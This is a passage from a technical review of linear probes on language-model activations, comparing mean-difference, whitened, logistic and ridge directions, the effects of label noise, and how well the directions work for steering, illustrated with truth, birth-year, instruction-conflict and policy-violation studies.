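
In the running example, with μ of length 4 in the ordinary coordinates and η = 0.1, the expected length is 6.4 instead of 8, and the direction is unchanged.

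Sampling error does change the direction. Each class mean averages n/2 deviations and has an error covariance of 2Σ/n. The errors of the two means are independent, so the error covariance of their difference is

4Σ/n.

With n = 200, the error has a standard deviation of about 27 in the dominant coordinate and 0.14 in each of the others. Across the 4,095 ordinary coordinates, the errors combine to a length of about 9. Random flips also add some error, but only along μ, where it changes the estimate's length. The estimated direction is typically about 77 degrees from μ, compared with 55 degrees if all variances were equal.

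At 55 degrees the probe still classifies about 99% of new examples correctly, because errors spread over thousands of coordinates mostly cancel. The error in the dominant coordinate cannot cancel, and it makes a typical value of 192 in that coordinate change the output by about 5,200, while the class difference changes it by about 26. The error's effect shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so it would take about 8 million training examples to make the two effects equal.

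Label noise has a modest effect by comparison. Flipping a fraction η of the labels is equivalent to multiplying n by (1 − 2η)², so flipping a tenth of them reduces the mean difference's accuracy about as much as discarding 36% of the examples.

### What whitening costs

Whitening divides the estimate's dominant coordinate by 36,855, which reduces its effect on the output from about 5,200 to about 0.14. The probe then classifies 99% of new examples correctly if Σ is known.

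In practice a researcher has to estimate Σ from examples. The deviations of 200 examples from their two class means span at most 198 directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse in 4,096 dimensions. Marks and Tegmark have the same problem with their number comparisons, because they train on 1,584 statements (80% of 1,980) and even their smallest model has 4,096 dimensions. One has to use a pseudo-inverse or add a small constant to every variance. Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹Δ for Gaussian classes, but the proof assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover a probe near its max-margin limit.

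The covariance could come from other texts. The table gives approximate accuracies on Gaussian data for probes that combine the mean difference from the 200 noisy examples with various covariances.

| Covariance used for whitening | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|
| None (plain mean difference) | 50% |
| Within-class covariance, known exactly | 99% |
| Within-class covariance, estimated from 8,192 other examples | 95% |
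| Within-class covariance, estimated from 4,500 other examples | 75% |
| Covariance around the means of the noisily labelled groups, known exactly | 66% |
| Covariance of all examples regardless of class, known exactly | 57% |

Sampling error in the estimated mean difference explains the last two rows. With an exact mean difference, all three kinds of covariance would give the same direction, because they differ only by a multiple of μμᵀ, and adding such a term to Σ changes the length of Σ⁻¹μ but not its direction. Distance between the classes adds variance along μ, so whitening with the covariance of all examples divides the signal by 17 but leaves the error in the other ordinary coordinates unchanged. Unlabelled text is useful for measuring effective rank, but its covariance can be a poor choice for whitening when there are few labelled examples.

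The minimum-norm least-squares probe, which corrects almost only for the dominant coordinate, reached about 96% without a separate estimate of Σ. Whitening helps here mostly through a single direction, and the other 4,095 account for most of the harm it does.

### Reading a concept and moving it

Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ describe different things, even when Σ is known perfectly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between filters and patterns that Haufe and colleagues introduced in neuroimaging in 2014. A *filter* is the best direction for reading a concept from the activations, and a *pattern* is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. For balanced classes with a common covariance, the filter is Σ⁻¹Δ and the pattern is Δ.

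In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s + e. The label y is +1 or −1, the nuisance s has standard deviation 2, and e has standard deviation 0.5. Changing y from −1 to +1 moves the activation by (2, 0), so the pattern lies along x₁. The filter is proportional to (1, −0.94). It uses x₂ to cancel most of the nuisance, like the best rule in the earlier shared-noise example, even though x₂ does not depend on the label. The filter classifies 98% of examples correctly, compared with 69% for the pattern.

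The pattern is better than the filter for deleting the concept. Projecting out x₁ leaves only x₂, from which no probe can predict y. If a researcher projects out the filter instead, a new probe still gets about 59% right. Marks and Tegmark cite a general theorem by Belrose and colleagues that no linear predictor does better than a constant when the class means are equal.

The distinction also helps explain their intervention experiment. They asked LLaMA-2 whether statements translating Spanish words were true, and added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. In the table, 0 means the answers did not change, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the result for logistic regression first, then for the mean difference.

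| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
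| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

With the truth datasets, the mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The mean difference's advantage was large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model.

Part of this advantage follows from the set-up. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's step to move the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. For the mean-difference probe, this step is Δ itself, while for any other probe it is the shorter projection of Δ onto that probe's direction. If the probe's direction were at 80 degrees to Δ, the step would be about a sixth as long as Δ. The experiment therefore compares steps that differ in length as well as direction.

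Adding the whole of Δ is also the only step that moves every linear function of the activations by exactly the average difference between the classes. The filter's step guarantees this only for the filter's own output. In the two-coordinate example, that step is about (1.06, −1.0). A later layer that reads x₁ alone would receive about half the usual change, and x₂ would move even though changing the label never moves it. Later layers of a transformer aren't linear, so this doesn't guarantee that adding Δ will work, but it is a reason to expect adding Δ to work better than the filter's step.

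However, Δ contains everything that differs between the two groups, including properties other than truth. The mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the scores of the truth directions, although the corresponding probes were poor at classifying truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest the score may be high because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. A strong effect on the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

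### From filter to pattern on Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues tested directions between the filter and the pattern. For a direction v, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between v·x and the concept, and V(v) the variance of v·x. They chose the unit vector v that maximises

R²(v) V(v)^γ.

With γ = 0, only correlation counts, so the result is the filter. With γ = 1, the product equals (v·Δ)²/4, which is largest when v points along Δ, so the result is the mean difference. As γ increases beyond 1, v turns towards the leading principal component. Increasing a ridge penalty also moves v from the filter to the mean difference, along another path.

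Fel and colleagues ran their test on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training images the background always matched the bird, so a classifier could rely on either. They trained classifiers on frozen activations from DINOv2, a vision model, and penalised them for depending on the background direction v. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handled worst.

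At the filter end, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and fell as the direction approached the principal component. In related experiments with the mean difference, worst-group accuracy was above 95% for the linear classifier and 94% for the nonlinear one. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better than with the mean difference, so the pattern is a good choice but not the only good one.

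Fel and colleagues suggest that the filter fails because it points along coordinates with little variance. Penalising those coordinates still lets the classifier use the background through coordinates with more variance. This evidence comes from a vision model and concerns where to apply a penalty, so it does not directly establish which direction a language model uses for truth.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, also cite Haufe and colleagues when they build directions from class means instead of probe weights. For each question, they copied activations from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a direct prompt and grouped them by whether they led to the right answer. Turning the direct prompt's last activation towards the mean of the successful group minus half the mean of the unsuccessful group raised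 LLaMA 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. Using the average of these directions over a whole task did not improve accuracy. A direction built from class means can therefore work for one input but not when averaged over many. Building the directions here also required knowing the right answers.

### Directions that agree and directions that don't

In some datasets the choice of method hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared mean differences with logistic regression directions in two newer models, using 50 scenarios for each trait and averaging the activations over each response. The cosines below are averages over layers.

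| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to the greater overlap between honest and dishonest responses in Qwen. When classes overlap, logistic regression reduces classification errors by using a direction that differs from Δ.

The way logistic regression starts helps explain the agreement elsewhere. At w = 0, every example has equal weight in the gradient, so with balanced classes and centred data, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the mean difference. If the classes are far apart, the probe may need little further adjustment, particularly if a ridge penalty keeps w short. A cosine of 0.99 may therefore reflect well-separated classes and a fit that stayed near its starting point as much as any property of the concept.

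Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model contradictory system and user instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and one to answer in plain prose, and trained probes to predict which instruction it would follow. The mean difference had an average absolute cosine of only 0.022 with Σ⁻¹Δ and 0.069 with the logistic regression direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

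Whitening gave the best predictions. At each method's best layer, the balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) was 97% for Σ⁻¹Δ, 92% for logistic regression and 81% for the mean difference. The mean difference did barely better than a classifier that knew only the type and wording of the instructions, which reached 80%.

A single low-variance coordinate is enough to produce such results. Suppose one coordinate has standard deviation 1 and class means of ±1, while another has standard deviation 0.01 and class means of ±0.02. The mean difference lies almost entirely along the first coordinate and classifies 84% of examples correctly. The whitened direction, (1, 200), lies almost entirely along the second and classifies 99% correctly. The cosine between the two directions is 0.025. Whitening multiplies the second coordinate by 100, so its small but consistent class difference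 becomes the larger of the two. Whitening would also amplify a small difference that arose by chance.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make the model follow the system's instruction by adding directions to its activations. Across four kinds of conflict, the model followed that instruction in 13.2% of its coherent responses without intervention. Adding the whitened direction raised this only to 15.6% and also led to refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four directions, each from a logistic probe trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. The direction from a single probe trained on all four kinds together was much less effective, although it had a high cosine similarity with that average.

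This is strong evidence that the best direction for prediction can be a poor one for intervention. It is weaker evidence on whether the mean difference is better, because the main experiments did not steer with it.

### Whitening a few directions

The case for whitening is stronger when a method uses only high-variance directions. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, wanted to detect responses that break an organisation's rules. They collected last-token activations from compliant responses, found their principal components, kept the 15 with the most variance and scaled each to variance 1. They score a new response by its distance from the average compliant one and count it as a violation if that distance exceeds a threshold.

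Without whitening, one high-variance component could determine nearly the whole distance. A component with a standard deviation of about 192 would add 36,855 to the squared distance on average, while a component with a standard deviation of 1 would add 1. After whitening, each of the 15 components adds 1 on average for compliant responses, and an unusual value in any of them can reveal a violation.

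The method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 86.0% on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations governed by written policies. Logistic probes on Qwen3-8B's activations reached 63.8% when trained on all policy categories together and 44.7% when trained on each separately. Rachmil and colleagues had only 100 generated examples per category and used at most 80 of them to estimate the covariance, which is too few to whiten thousands of dimensions.

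The comparison favours their method as a whole, and whitening is only one part of it. The score measures distance in any direction, so it can detect kinds of violation that no single linear boundary would separate from compliant responses. Keeping 15 components also discards the low-variance directions that full whitening would enlarge. The result supports whitening a few well-estimated directions, but it is not evidence for applying Σ⁻¹ to an entire residual stream.

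### Stability across samples and labels

A direction that changes with each new sample of examples is hard to interpret, even if it predicts well. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured how stable the direction between pleased and annoyed messages is in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each of three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, they repeatedly split 15 topics into two groups, computed a mean difference from each group and took the cosine between the two.

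With last-token activations, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the Yoruba case with a cosine of 0.10, a logistic probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly.

Low agreement can accompany much better accuracy than that. If two estimates come from separate samples of n examples each, the expected cosine is roughly

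‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 4 tr(Σ)/n),

where Δ is the expected mean difference and no single direction dominates the variance. In the equal-variance version of the running example, with 100 examples in each sample, this is only 0.20. Each estimate nevertheless classifies about 96% of new examples correctly, because the errors lie in thousands of different directions. A dominant noisy coordinate produces a different pattern. Both estimates then lie mostly along that coordinate, so their cosine is often large, but it is positive or negative depending on whether the two errors happen to have the same sign. One split of the data could make a useless direction look very stable.

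Said and colleagues also compared mean differences with the weights of logistic probes trained on the same halves. The mean differences agreed better between halves in all 23 cases with a usable layer, and in 17 of them the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. The 4Σ/n formula gives some reason to expect this, since it involves no inverse of Σ. But they trained the logistic probes on standardised activations and then converted the weights back, which enlarges errors in low-variance coordinates, so part of the logistic weights' instability may come from the scaling.

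A stable direction can also represent the wrong property. When Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens of Yoruba messages in AfroLlama, the mean differences at layer 2 agreed closely, with a cosine of 0.94. But the direction was nearly identical to one that separated long messages from short ones (absolute cosine 0.997). A massive activation at the start marker could produce this, because it leaves a length signal in averaged activations, but they did not test for such an activation.

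Deliberate changes to the labels can move a truth probe in ways that random flips do not. Suppose someone relabels a random fifth of the true statements as false. With 100 statements in each class, the group labelled false then contains 20 true ones and has its mean at −0.67μ, while the group labelled true keeps its mean at μ. The mean difference still points along μ, but the midpoint between the groups moves from 0 to 0.17μ, so the probe classifies somewhat fewer statements as true. A researcher can correct this threshold with a few reliable labels.

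Relabelling a distinct kind of statement changes the direction of the mean difference. CommonClaim, one of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark adapted, includes claims that its annotators judged neither true nor false. Marks and Tegmark left these out, but a researcher who kept them would have to choose a label. Suppose we add 50 such claims to 100 true and 100 false statements, and the mean of the added claims is as far from the centre as the other two means but at right angles to μ. Labelling the added claims true turns the mean difference 11.3 degrees towards their mean, and labelling them false turns it 11.3 degrees away, so the choice rotates the boundary by 23 degrees. If their mean is three times as far from the centre, the rotation is 62 degrees. More examples of the same kinds would make either boundary more stable across samples but would not bring the two boundaries closer together.

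## Ridge penalties and quiet directions: the birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B

Most of the problems described so far came from directions with too much variance, but directions with very little variance can also mislead a probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. The probe that fitted the data best pointed in a direction that had almost no effect on the model's answers.

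### Swapping birth years between two people

Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts, each with a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next token was the digit for the decade. They recorded the layer 8 activation at the last token of each name. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9.

To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. They ran the model on the first person's prompt, but replaced only the activation's value along that direction with the second person's. If the model reads the birth year from that direction, its expected decade should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the second person's true decade.

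They compared three directions, found by least squares, ridge regression and Distributed Alignment Search. The first two methods fit a direction to predict the birth year, while Distributed Alignment Search uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations between inputs best produces the intended change in the model's output.

| Direction | Squared error in predicting birth year (variance 1) | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the causally trained direction |
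|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Causally trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares fits best, but its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. Ridge fits worse but roughly halves the loss. The root-mean-square errors are 3.7 decades for least squares, 2.7 for ridge and 2.5 for the causally trained direction. Some of the remaining error may come from birth years the model gets wrong, because the loss uses the person's true decade.

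The size of the swap explains part of the gap. Two people typically differ about 13.5 times as much along the ridge direction as along the least-squares direction, so the least-squares swap barely changes the activation. This is a fair test of whether the model uses the variation that occurs along a direction, but it doesn't show what a larger change along that direction would do.

### Why least squares inflates quiet components

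The explanation starts from the principal components of the centred activations. The coordinates z of the training examples along different components are uncorrelated, so the ridge objective splits into a separate problem for each component. With f for the centred target, each weight w minimises

Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n),

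where σ² is the variance along the component. Least squares is the case λ = 0.

Suppose a component with standard deviation σ has no true relation to the target, and the target has variance 1. In a sample of n examples, their covariance still won't be exactly zero, but typically about σ/√n in size. Least squares divides this by σ², so the weight is typically about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as the component gets quieter. With a ridge penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero instead.

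Suppose one component has standard deviation 2 and a covariance of 0.6 with the birth year, while another has standard deviation 0.01 and is unrelated to it. With 8,000 examples, least squares gives the useful component a weight of 0.15 and the useless one a weight of about 1.1. The probe's direction is then 82 degrees from the useful component, even though the useless one changes the output by only about 4% as much as the useful one does. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, λ/n is 1.25 and the weights shrink to 0.11 and 0.0001.

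A single quiet component hardly affects predictions, but thousands of them together do. Emneby and colleagues fitted and evaluated most of their probes on the same data. In one check with an 80/20 split, the error of least squares rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out examples, while the error of ridge rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The least-squares errors match textbook formulas almost exactly. If the best linear rule leaves an error of s, the expected training error is s(1 − p/n) and the test error for Gaussian data is about s/(1 − p/n). The training error of 0.067 on all 8,000 examples implies that s is about 0.14. With 6,400 training examples, the formulas then give 0.05 and 0.38.

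The least-squares probe in Llama-2-7B was plainly overfitting, and a held-out test would have shown it. The covariances support this explanation. The researchers found the components on one half of the prompts and measured their covariances with birth year on the other half. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 are more than the roughly 11 expected by chance, so a small minority of components does carry information about birth year.

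They also checked whether the quiet components affect the model's answers in combination. They reran the causal search using only the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, which held 35% of the probe's squared weight. They found no direction that affected the answers.

### A toy transformer without sampling noise

Emneby and colleagues also report a result that sampling noise can't explain. It comes from a four-layer transformer with 64 coordinates, which an earlier team had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. In this kind of model, a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. The best predictions are based on a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Both the correct belief and the correct prediction for any belief can be calculated exactly.

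They fitted probes for the belief on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so there was no sample to overfit. Least squares had a squared error of 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for ridge. But when they used the probes to move the model's belief, the intervention loss was 0.21 for least squares and 0.002 for ridge. Least squares also predicted about ten times better than ridge on held-out sequences in a separate split, so choosing the probe by held-out error would have selected the one that didn't work for intervention.

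One component held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, though its variance was only about 10⁻¹⁸. The activations came from the final LayerNorm. If the researchers recorded them after it subtracted each vector's mean, one direction would vary only through rounding error, and this component may be that direction. Discarding such a component before fitting would be sensible but might not be enough. The seven components with the most weight held over 99.9% of the total, and a causal search within them also found nothing that worked.

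Some of the failure may instead come from the difference between filters and patterns, which doesn't depend on sampling noise. As λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to cov(z, f), which serves as the pattern when the target is continuous.

The evidence that ridge finds directions a model uses is more limited than the evidence against least squares. Emneby and colleagues chose λ from about a dozen candidates by intervention loss, so their ridge probe had causal information that an ordinary probe lacks. They tested one language model and one attribute, with a continuous target rather than a yes-or-no label. Their theory shows that ridge removes one known cause of failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting direction is one the model uses.

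### Both ends of the spectrum

In the birth-year experiment, the intervention loss fell as the penalty λ increased and then rose again, so a larger penalty is not always better. Emneby and colleagues point out that a high-variance component unrelated to the target gets no weight in the limit of a large penalty. This is true of the exact covariance, but the sampling error in a covariance grows with the component's standard deviation. Their largest component had a variance of 25,570, which makes its typical chance covariance about 1.8. With a very large penalty, ridge regression would no longer divide that covariance by the component's variance.

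That component may come from massive activations, although the researchers don't identify it. A name ending in "Jr." has a full stop as its last token, and the first full stop has massive activations in this model. About 33 such names among the 8,000, each with a value of 2,500 in one coordinate, would produce a variance of that size.

The running example shows the same trade-off. The table gives the approximate accuracy of ridge regression on correct labels when μ has length 4 in the ordinary coordinates.

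| Ridge penalty λ | All variances equal | One noisy dimension with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| 4,096 | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| 40,000 | 98.8% | 84% |
| 400,000 | 98.9% | 60% |

When all dimensions have equal variance, increasing the penalty keeps improving the probe because it stops the weights from fitting the wrong labels. When one noisy dimension dominates, increasing the penalty shrinks the useful weights long before it affects the weight on that dimension. The best penalty must therefore be large enough to restrain the weights on the quiet directions but small enough to preserve the correction for the dominant dimension.

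Rescaling the inputs changes how much a ridge penalty shrinks the weights in each direction. Whitening with the training covariance gives every component a variance of 1, so ridge regression multiplies every least-squares weight by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ/n). For any λ, the probe then has the same direction in the original coordinates as the least-squares probe. Whitening the 8,000 birth-year activations before fitting would therefore remove all of the ridge penalty's benefit to the probe's direction.

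Standardising raises the variance of quiet coordinates in the same way, but some quiet directions remain. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, the variance along the direction of their difference is only 0.01, so a ridge penalty still shrinks the probe's weight along it.

### A tuned penalty for logistic probes

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the logistic version of a ridge probe. They standardise last-token activations, try 100 penalty strengths and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. They then refit the probe on the combined training and validation examples and convert its weights back to the original coordinates.

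They tested the method on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets covered tasks such as sentiment, factual statements, hate speech and sarcasm. At the best layer for each of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the tuned probe averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a more elaborate method called xRFM and 85.4% for Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which estimates a distribution of directions instead of one. The best layer was chosen by test accuracy, so all three averages are slightly optimistic.

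This is good evidence that a simple penalised probe can match more complicated ones. It is weaker evidence that tuning the penalty helps, because the comparison doesn't include the same probe with a fixed penalty. Some penalty is clearly needed, because an unpenalised logistic fit never converges when a linear classifier can separate the training labels perfectly. In a separate check on six datasets and 28 layers, this happened in 152 of 168 cases.

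Gao and colleagues also tested whether the direction stays the same when the training data change. For six combinations of model and dataset, they trained each probe 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the examples each time, and averaged the absolute cosine between the resulting directions.

| Method | Average cosine, range over six combinations |
|---|---|
| Tuned ridge probe | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| xRFM | 0.73 to 0.83 |
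| Gaussian Concept Subspace | 0.93 to 0.99 |

Overlap between the runs inflates these values. Any two runs share about 80% of their examples, so even a mean-difference probe fitted to pure noise would score about 0.8. Against that baseline, 0.98 indicates a stable direction, but 0.87 is compatible with a direction that would change a lot on an entirely new sample.

The conversion back to the original coordinates may also affect stability. The formula in the main text divides each weight by the coordinate's standard deviation, which enlarges the weights on quiet coordinates. The detailed pseudocode instead divides by the standard deviation or by 1, whichever is larger. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, coordinates with standard deviations below 1 kept their standardised weights. That would limit the inflation of weights on quiet coordinates, but the converted probe would no longer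 match the fitted one.

Their steering results are weak evidence about whether the models use these directions. They added just enough of each direction for the probe to assign the target concept a probability close to 1. The probe's output reached the target in every case, but this was guaranteed because the formula solves for the step that produces that output. In the one printed example of steering towards hate speech, the model still wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

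### How far the Gaussian theory reaches

Gao and colleagues support their method with a theory of penalised logistic regression, adapted from earlier work by Salehi and colleagues. It assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs and labels drawn at random from a logistic rule. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions p grow together at a fixed ratio n/p. The fitted weight vector has a component of length a along the true direction and a component of length s perpendicular to it. In the limit, a and s converge to values that depend only on n/p, the penalty and the signal strength.

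The ratio a/s determines how well the probe recovers the direction. The probe's cosine with the true direction is a/√(a² + s²), and two probes trained on separate samples have an expected cosine of about a²/(a² + s²). If a = s, each probe is 45 degrees from the true direction and the two probes are about 60 degrees apart. A good penalty makes a large relative to s, which brings the probes closer both to the true direction and to each other.

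To test the theory on real activations, the researchers varied the number of training examples in 12 settings, covering two models, three datasets and two layers. They compared the probe's accuracy with the theory's prediction. The median rank correlation was 0.86, and the median linear correlation was 0.90.

This agreement is weak support for the Gaussian model. Each correlation rests on six training sizes, and the researchers report the penalty that gave the best rank correlation in each setting. Accuracy usually rises with more examples, so any prediction that also rises would score well. The prediction also uses quantities estimated from the trained probe's scores, so the comparison doesn't test whether the theory can calculate those quantities in advance. The correlation can also be high even if the predicted accuracies are far from the real ones.

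The theory assumes isotropic inputs, which have no quiet or loud directions, so it can't describe the problem in the birth-year experiment. Standardising the activations doesn't remove these directions, because the coordinates remain correlated. Gaussian universality, even where it holds, doesn't justify assuming isotropy, because it replaces the data with Gaussian data that has the same covariance.

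### Keeping only the leading components

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight on each principal component by σ²/(σ² + λ/n), where σ² is the component's variance. In the birth-year probe, λ/n is 1.25, so a component of variance 12.5 keeps 91% of its weight and one of variance 0.0125 keeps 1%. Fitting the probe on the leading principal components alone replaces this gradual decline with a cut-off, so those components keep all of their weight and the rest keep none.

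Truncation can work very well. In the running example, the variance of 17 along μ is large enough that the second principal component of 200 examples, computed without labels, lies about 51 degrees from μ. A least-squares probe on the first two components would classify about 99% of new examples correctly despite the flipped labels, compared with 96% for the minimum-norm probe on all 4,096 dimensions. But if μ were shorter than about 2.1, sampling noise would prevent any leading component from pointing towards it. Real activations also have many other directions of moderate variance, so a concept might appear only after hundreds of components.

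In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) keep 64 components of the activations of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They argue that a few components capture most of the task-relevant variation, and that a shared low-dimensional space makes probes easier to compare. On last tokens, their logistic probes distinguished rhetorical questions from genuine ones with an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter data and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit data. The Reddit set had 384 training examples, fewer than either model has dimensions but six times the number of components. A probe on 64 components is therefore much less able to memorise wrong labels than a probe on all the dimensions.

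Restricting the space doesn't determine which direction the probe finds. On the Twitter data, the cosine between the mean difference and the logistic direction was mostly below 0.7. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, but they often shared less than 20% of their top-ranked questions with probes trained on that second dataset. Yao and colleagues attribute this to different kinds of rhetorical question. Part of the disagreement could also come from the truncation, because they computed the 64 components separately for each dataset.

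Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of restraint in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They applied ridge regression to the leading components to focus the probe on features the model uses. They gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov models and probed for the belief about the hidden state. Probes on 9 of the 2,048 components did well in the early and late layers, and probes on 243 recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

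But the model doesn't necessarily use the leading components. For processes that require a long memory, 8 components were enough to read the belief in layers 0 to 2, but replacing the whole activation there with one from another sequence didn't change the prediction to match. In later layers, replacing only those 8 components worked. Dai and colleagues found an even clearer failure in OLMo-2-1B, where probes recovered the belief well but no replacement had the expected effect.

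### Truth is not always the first component

The cut-off is riskier when it keeps very few components. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) studied layer 16 activations of Llama-2-7B on pairs of texts, one true and one false. They subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, computed the principal components of these differences and tested each of the first five as a truth probe. They did this at the token that gives the answer and at the full stop after it.

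| Dataset | Best component at the answer | Best component at the full stop | Accuracy of the first component at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 1st, 100% | 4th, 94% | 56% |
| Spanish translations | 1st, 98% | 1st, 99% | 99% |
| Cities | 1st, 99% | 2nd, 97% | 51% |
| Amazon reviews | 1st, 94% | 2nd, 92% | 53% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1st, 87% | 1st, 87% | 87% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 2nd, 71% | 5th, 65% | 49% |
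| Entailment (RTE) | 2nd, 68% | 2nd, 66% | 58% |

A researcher who kept only the first component would conclude that the model doesn't represent truth about cities at the full stop, even though the second component predicts it with 97% accuracy. Variation in massive activations could explain why the first component fails, since a city statement ends at its first full stop. The Spanish translations are evidence against this as a general explanation, because they have a similar form and their first component does predict truth.

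Subtracting within pairs also removes much of what the two texts share, such as their topic, so truth would probably appear in a later component of the raw activations than it does in this table. Keeping 64 components is more likely to include it than keeping one, but the right number depends on the dataset and the token.

Contrast-Consistent Search, Schouten and Bloem's main subject, also has trouble with quiet directions. It trains a probe without labels by requiring the probe's probabilities for two opposite statements to add up to one. A probe along a direction in which the activations barely vary meets this requirement easily, because it gives both statements a probability near 0.5. Probes trained with this requirement alone reached 60% to 70% accuracy on five datasets where the full method reached 87% to 100%. On the film reviews, the directions these probes found had almost no length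 in the leading components.

The full method adds a reward for confident answers, which turns the probe towards high-variance directions. Schouten and Bloem argue that this is the wrong correction because it favours these directions even when the truth direction has lower variance. They instead compare the variance of the pair differences along each direction with the variance of the original activations. A version based on the ratio of the two variances reached 99% on cities at the full stop and 94% on number comparisons, where the first principal component had been close to chance.

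### Flipping the labels of ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested label noise on activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They compared ridge-penalised logistic regression with a probe on 128 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few interpretable features. They expected these features to make the probe less sensitive to wrong labels, but the autoencoder probe gave no meaningful improvement at any of the 11 noise rates. Their conclusions are about the difference between the two probes, which doesn't show how much accuracy an ordinary probe loses at each rate.

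The table shows how much the loss can depend on the penalty. It gives approximate accuracy on correct labels, calculated for the equal-variance version of the running example.

| Share of labels flipped | No penalty | Very large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.2 | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| 0.3 | 78.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 65.2% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

With clean labels the two probes are almost equally good, so comparing them only on clean data would give no reason to use a large penalty. At a label noise rate of η = 0.2, the unpenalised probe makes more than three times as many errors as the probe with the very large penalty. If one noisy dimension were dominant, the very large penalty would fail at every noise rate.

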